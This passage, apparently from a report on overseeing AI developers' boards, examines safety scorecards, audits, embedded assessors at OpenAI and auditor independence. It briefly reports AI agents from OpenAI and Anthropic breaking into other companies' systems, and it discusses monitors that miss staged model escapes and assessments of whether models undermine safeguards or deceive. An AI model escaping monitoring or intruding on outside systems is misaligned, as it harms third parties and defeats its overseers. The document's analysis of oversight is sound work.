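The institute's whistleblowing scores show how much a ranking can depend on how the scorer treats missing evidence. Five of the 29 parts concern how a company investigates reports. The institute scores each of these from 0 to 10 and gives 0 where it has no information. Anthropic scored 5, 0, 0, 10 and 0 on the five parts, while OpenAI scored 3, 10, 10, 5 and 0.

The first column of figures in this table averages all five scores, as the institute does. The second leaves out the zeros. The third shows how far the average could move if every zero stood for missing information and the true score could be anything from 0 to 10.

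| Company | Zeros counted | Zeros left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.6 to 7.6 |
| Google | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Meta | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 to 7.6 |

Anthropic ranks third with the zeros counted and first without them. Some of the zeros may be real failings, such as a policy that sets no deadline for replying to the employee, so the true ranges are probably narrower. The scores alone do not show which zeros those are.

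Graders can count missing evidence as zero or leave it out of the score, and neither rule is right in general. If they count it as zero, a company that keeps a good practice private scores the same as one without it. But a company can score well under the other rule by publishing one excellent procedure and staying silent about the rest. Reporting a range of possible scores is more honest, though it attracts less attention. The range would be especially wide for boards, because directors' questions and minutes are nearly always secret.

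Wang and colleagues also counted missing evidence as zero, which had the largest effect on scores for the security of model weights. The average score in that category was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of these companies may have had weak security, while others may have had good reason not to disclose how they protect their models, since the details could help thieves. The researchers also acknowledge that a few of the companies largely do not develop models.

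Weights matter most when companies' scores are close. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 in the institute's index. If governance counted double, with an F worth 0 and a D- worth 0.7, Alibaba Cloud would move ahead, with about 0.85 to Z.ai's 0.75. The order at the top depends much less on the weights. OpenAI did at least as well as Google DeepMind in all six domains, so no choice of weights would put it behind. Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly better, and would lose first place only if that domain carried more than half of the total weight.

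Graders can also set weights without meaning to. Wang and colleagues split the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on letting outsiders report vulnerabilities into two. If every indicator counts equally, public reporting is worth 23% of the total and vulnerability reporting less than 7%. Weighting the commitments equally would make each worth 12.5% and help companies that publish little but reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities.

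### Did good grades go with fewer incidents?

If a scorecard measures safety, companies with high grades should have fewer serious incidents or handle them better. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so its grades could not have reflected the attack.

At first sight, the grades predicted incidents poorly. According to Seetharaman's *INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE*, a Reuters report in French translation, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies in the index, both disclosed that their agents had got into other companies' systems. If incidents had occurred at two of the nine companies at random, the chance of those being the top two would have been 1 in 36. OpenAI also came first in the study by Wang and colleagues, though that evidence was 18 months old by then.

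OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models and test them in dangerous ways, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. The institute also rewards transparency, and a transparent company is more likely to disclose an incident. A company with a failing grade could have had a worse incident that nobody outside has heard about. A link between good grades and reported incidents therefore doesn't show that good grades make incidents more likely.

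Nine companies are also too few to test convincingly whether grades correlate with incidents. With a sample of nine, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the grades quite useful, researchers would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Fewer than 29 developers do comparable work, and a fair comparison would also have to account for differences in their models' capabilities.

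Comparing how companies handled their incidents is even harder. The Los Angeles Times reports that the California attorney general's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". But the office's lawsuit is undecided and is against only one company, so it can't be used to judge whether that company responded better or worse than another.

The reviewers' written comments anticipated the July attack better than their grades did. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but they also warned that outside testing of its models had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The comments did not exactly predict the attack, which came from an internal evaluation rather than ordinary use by employees, but they did direct attention to the period before release, when it happened. They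 would have given a director a good question to ask in early July, whereas the C+ for risk assessment showed only that OpenAI was ahead of its rivals.

Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, also graded five of the companies after the incidents. It looked at six practices, including how companies control and monitor their models and how far they allow outside review. Seetharaman reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Guidelight agreed with the institute about the top three companies but ranked xAI above Meta, whereas the institute ranked Meta higher. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because both groups relied heavily on what the companies had published.

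### Do scorecards make companies disclose more?

A scorecard can be useful even if it predicts little. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices visible and comparable. When the institute released the previous edition, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed five leading companies' first-time participation in the survey and the important new information they gave the public.

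Google, for example, has no public whistleblower policy, and much of what outsiders know about its whistleblowing system comes from its answers to the institute's survey. Those answers helped Google score 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, just behind Anthropic's 5.7. Without the survey, the institute would have had to rely mainly on Google's general code of conduct.

But the pressure has limits. Five companies answered the survey again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered the previous one, did not. It also fell from fourth place to seventh, though this may have been for other reasons. No company scored above a C+ overall in either of the last two editions. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The threat of a bad grade did not prevent this, though the companies might have retreated further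 without the index.

The developers appear not to have published detailed replies to these scorecards, so their survey answers, which the institute prints in full, are the closest thing to a response. A company with a low score could object that the graders marked it down for withholding information it had never promised to publish. Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection because only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting. They respond that companies could usually publish some evidence without harming their security or profits, and that a company that makes a public promise should publish proof that it is keeping that promise.

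The survey could do more for people who want to judge boards. Its four headings cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, and none mentions directors. The institute could ask each company how many high-risk decisions its directors reviewed in the past year, how often they asked for more evidence, and how long they had to read the papers. If a company refused to answer, the institute could print a blank beside its name instead of scoring the refusal as zero.

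## Audits and independent assessors

Auditors can examine internal records that scorecards lack, such as test logs, staff messages and board papers. How much they learn about a board depends on what they check. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it could. An auditor could ask four questions about this.

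| Question | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Did staff follow the written procedure? | Whether they ran the tests before release and recorded the results |
| Do the controls work? | Whether hired attackers can get past the safeguards |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Whether the chance of harm is now small enough, given the model's benefits |
| Did the board do its job? | What the directors knew about the results, what they asked, and whether management fixed the problems they raised |

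An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedures by comparing its records with its safety framework, and can test the controls by attacking them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values, and there is no agreed limit. To judge the board, an auditor needs a standard of diligence and access to papers that directors rarely show to outsiders. Most proposals for auditing AI developers therefore focus on procedures and controls.

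These audits can still produce evidence about directors. If auditors find that a monitor misses half of all staged escapes, and the board's papers described the monitor as reliable, the directors had bad information. The auditors would need to investigate further to learn whether the directors should have noticed.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, divide the work of controlling risk into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023). The first line is the people who create and manage the risks, such as the researchers who train a model. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to an executive, seems to belong here. The third line is internal audit, a team that checks the work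 of the other two and reports to the board.

Suppose researchers skip two required tests before a release, and the risk specialists approve it anyway because they trust the researchers. An internal auditor who picks that release at random and compares the test logs with the framework will find that the tests are missing. The main advantage of this arrangement is that she can report the problem to the directors without the chief executive's permission. The Baker Panel wanted BP's independent monitor to report to the directors for much the same reason.

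In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that an internal audit team could identify ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He accepted that it might not be enough but thought developers should not skip such an obvious first step.

The "three lines" model has a mixed record in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake if its best researchers regarded an audit job as a demotion. Internal auditors may also own shares in the company, so a delayed launch could cost them money.

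A developer can also have an internal audit team that doesn't examine its safety commitments. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but a developer could satisfy the rule with accounting experts who know nothing about capability tests.

Internal auditors cannot credibly grade the board, because they work for it, but an outside assessor can use their files. The assessor could count the serious findings the auditors sent to the directors, and check how long each stayed open and whether the head of audit ever met the directors without executives in the room. If a finding stayed open for a year and the board's minutes recorded no questions about it, that would be strong evidence of poor oversight.

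### Compliance reviews

Outside reviewers have less reason than employees to protect the company. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed that an independent party check whether a developer is following its own framework. They expected such reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they also listed drawbacks, including cost, the risk of leaks and the damage a bad result could do to the company's reputation.

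Much of the paper covers practical choices, such as who should do the review, which records they should see, how they should grade compliance and how much the company should publish. For each choice, Homewood and colleagues set out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a developer could start with the minimalist one.

A compliance reviewer could check whether a developer has kept its framework's promises about directors. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy required executives to send the board their evidence before going ahead with some models, so a reviewer could compare the time they sent it with the time of the release. If executives emailed the evidence at nine in the morning and released the model at ten, Anthropic would have complied with the policy, though no director would have had time to study the evidence.

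The reviewer also has to accept the framework as written. A company can weaken a commitment a month before its review and pass, unless the reviewer's task includes examining changes to the framework and how the board approved them.

### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues described a broader kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would have secure access to a developer's unpublished information, which they would use to verify its safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. Brundage leads a non-profit that promotes such audits, so he has an interest in their adoption, though not the commercial interest of a firm that sells them.

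The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels do not grade the company, so a developer could get a very poor result from an audit at the highest level.

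Financial auditors similarly distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. For limited assurance, they report that nothing they saw suggested the figures were wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that, in their opinion, the figures are fair. Someone who reads only the word "audited" may not know which kind of assurance a company paid for.

The level would make a large difference to an audit of a board. Suppose a developer claims that its safety committee reviews every high-risk release. An auditor at a low level might read 20 sets of minutes that the company has chosen and find a review in each. That would be almost no evidence, since a release that never reached the committee would have no minutes. An auditor with better access could take 20 high-risk releases at random from the engineers' own records and look for the matching reviews. If all 20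 had one, the auditor could be 95% confident that the committee had missed no more than about 14% of such releases:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

With 60 releases the limit falls to about 5%. Neither sample would show whether the committee's questions were any good.

### The White House Accord's four layers

The six companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 promised to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and oversees management's response.

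To see how the layers could work together, suppose engineers build a monitor meant to stop models from escaping a test environment. The internal team stages 50 escapes, and the monitor catches 45. An outside assessor then tries methods the team had not thought of, and the monitor catches only 20 of 50. The assessor's report goes to the board committee, which asks management to fix the monitor and give a date for the repair. In June the committee asks the assessor to repeat the test.

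In this example, an outsider could judge the committee fairly well from the dates when the report arrived, when the directors discussed it, and when they had the repair tested. A committee that filed the report and did nothing more would have only the first date on record.

The Accord is voluntary and fixes no common auditor or test method. Avani Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report on controls it helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on assessors' work.

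Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of accredited assurance, so her proposals would probably bring it business. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That auditor would also benefit, but the worry is reasonable, because buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a quick one will usually choose the quick one for its lower price. The rules both auditors want could still exclude small non-profits that have excellent AI researchers but no accreditation. Desai notes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

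OpenAI has published more about its outside assessments than most other signatories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements it announced in November to its Accord commitments. No comparable terms from Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI appear to be public.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has used outside testers for years, mainly to examine finished or nearly finished models. It has described how outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. These arrangements gave the company a good deal of control. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR reviewed its tests of whether someone could retrain the model to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) published an account of the review that October and disclosed that it had to submit the text to OpenAI for approval. METR's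 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, and METR mentioned no directors among the recipients.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation, which exposed a gap in this kind of testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover all its uses. It wants outside evaluators to work at AI developers with the same access as employees.

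On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. All four will study alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend. The table combines OpenAI's description, which thezvi quotes at length, with what the assessors have published.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards during training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months |
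| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |

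Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what access assessors get in practice. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and safety cases. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

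Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to check that promise, since a company can usually find a security reason for keeping an embarrassing document private.

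The assessors can publish their conclusions, with restrictions:

- Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
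- Both can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

An assessor's right to describe the restrictions on its work is valuable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Readers will then be able to tell whether Transluce looked and found nothing or was refused access, which most earlier reports on OpenAI's models left unclear.

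The terms most useful for judging the board involve the Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, including the results on internal models that the public will never see.

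This gives the directors a source of safety information that management does not write, and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. If Transluce reports in January that an alignment test misses a common kind of deception, and OpenAI relies on the same test for a release in March, someone can ask the committee what it did in the meantime. The arrangement has a weakness as a way of settling disputes, because directors of the commercial company probably still hold most of the committee's seats. But Transluce can publish how a dispute over access ended, so outsiders may learn whether the committee ever sided with an assessor.

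### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. The November agreements fall well short of that promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, sets out the main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks management has misled the directors is unlikely to contact Apollo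 on those terms, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Slack messages would be especially useful to someone assessing a board. They could show that staff had argued about how to describe a failed test and that a manager had removed the worst figure from the board's slides, which the final slides and minutes would not record. If OpenAI objects that employees also discuss customers, colleagues and secrets on Slack, it could let assessors search only the channels about safety decisions.

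Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows how outside evaluators' access works because he was their technical contact after the July attack, but he is hardly neutral about OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

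Apollo is also dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. A model that behaves well in the part of training Apollo can see might still have learned to undermine safeguards in another part.

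OpenAI says in its defence that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is plausible for a pilot. No law forced OpenAI to invite the assessors, and they gain access that outsiders have seldom had. A company that had just suffered a major security failure also had good reason to be careful about whom it let into its systems. But Altman's promise in September did not include those qualifications. A board that takes public promises seriously should ask management either to set a date for keeping this one or to correct it publicly.

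Assessors who are given more access also need time and staff to use it. When METR and a researcher from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident. Assessors with an employee's access would have even more to read.

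Thezvi's more basic objection to the scope is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine models, tests and monitors, so they mostly assess whether the controls work. Even four excellent reports would not compare OpenAI's conduct with its Preparedness Framework or examine how its directors enforce it.

Anthropic's arrangements put more weight on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which its Risk Reports address. Its directors can help trigger an outside review of some of these reports by judging the redactions significant. In October 2025 METR also published its own review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. A reviewer of a written argument can spot faulty reasoning but may miss facts the company left out. An embedded evaluator would help find such omissions. Anthropic's September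 pledge should be judged, like OpenAI's, by how many people it admits, how long they can stay, what they may read, and who can refuse them.

### Audit laws

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes developers hire an outside auditor. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois's SB 315 combines published safety frameworks with outside audits. If an auditor compares a developer with its own framework, the public will learn about the board only where the framework gives directors specific duties. For example, an auditor can't test whether directors complied with a provision that the board "may review" a decision, because it doesn't require them to do anything.

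As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If certification also protected directors in practice, an idle board could rely on the certificate instead of asking questions.

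AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. It is closer to what Desai wants, since an auditor with a public record of complaints would be easier to avoid. But a register does not ensure that listed auditors are competent, and complaints will be rare if nobody outside the company sees the audit.

Legislators could also assign the assessments to public officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a developer's policy proposals, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Officials would not have to please a client, but they would need expert staff, whom developers can pay much more. Independence from fees is also not enough to ensure effective oversight, as American bank supervisors showed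 when they failed to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to soften bad news, even if the client doesn't ask for that. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship, writing it costs the auditor $2 million in fees on average. There are so few frontier developers that a lost client would be hard to replace.

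In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. To make auditors more independent, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the board's audit committee, rather than management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor of a listed American company. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner to be replaced after five years, and created a public body to inspect auditors.

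OpenAI's assessors differ considerably in how well they meet these standards. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace and equipment. It still depends partly on OpenAI, because it hopes to do a larger assessment in 2027 and needs OpenAI's agreement. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI on preventing models from scheming, so it may end up assessing methods it helped to test. Goodfire will give its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve the models. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but a financial auditor could not help build a client's accounting system and then give an opinion on it. OpenAI's published protocols do include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

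There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

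The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Rechecking probably works better for pollution than for AI safety. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. Still, developers could copy much of the scheme. The six signatories of the Accord could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the assessors, and have a second team repeat a tenth of the tests. This would make it harder for them to choose a lenient assessor.

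Having a board committee choose the auditor, as American law does for financial audits, would work for audits of controls. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could select the assessors, set their scope and approve any refusal to give them access. This would not work for an audit of the committee itself, because its members would be choosing their own assessors.

### An outside review of the board

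British listed companies already have a form of audit that examines the board directly. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024), boards should review their own performance every year, and companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest listed companies, should have an outsider conduct the review at least every three years. A company that does not follow this provision must explain why. The annual report must name the reviewer, disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors, and describe how the review worked and what came of it.

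The reviewer typically interviews the directors, reads board papers and may sit in on a meeting. This gives more direct evidence of the board's conduct than any of the AI assessments, but the usual purpose is to help the board improve, not to inform outsiders about its quality. The chair commissions the review, and the company writes the published summary. A reviewer who criticizes the directors may not be hired again by that chair or by others the chair knows. In 2021 the Chartered Governance Institute, which had examined the market at the British government's request, proposed a voluntary code of practice for reviewers.

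An AI developer could adapt the method by having the reviewer trace particular decisions. The reviewer might choose eight from a list of all the year's high-risk decisions, including any that never reached the board. For each, she would establish what staff knew, when the directors heard about it, what they asked, what management changed, and whether anyone checked the change. She would also interview safety staff in confidence. OpenAI's decision of 7 July to restart its cybersecurity evaluations would be an ideal case, regardless of what the SSC knew.

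The WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal shows that this kind of access is possible, and a study of eight decisions would probably need far fewer documents. A yearly review would suit AI developers better than the British three-year interval, because a developer may release several major models and replace half its directors in three years.

The reviewer's grades should also be reliable. Two reviewers could grade the same decisions separately before comparing notes, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose each marks the board's work as adequate in 90% of cases. If they were marking at random, they would still agree 82% of the time:

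0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the assessors agreed on seven out of eight decisions, that would be barely better than chance. They would learn more by choosing some difficult cases and writing down in advance what adequate questioning by the board would have looked like in each.

Someone other than the board should choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a natural candidate, because it has no financial stake in the company and elects directors, so it needs to know which directors are doing their job. At OpenAI, the Foundation would normally have that role, but most of its directors also sit on the board under review. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could instead approve the reviewer and receive the full report. OpenAI would publish the reviewer's name, fee and other ties to the company, the number of decisions examined, and the changes the board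 agreed to make. California is now suing OpenAI, and the company might well object to the involvement of that state's attorney general, so Delaware's could take the lead.
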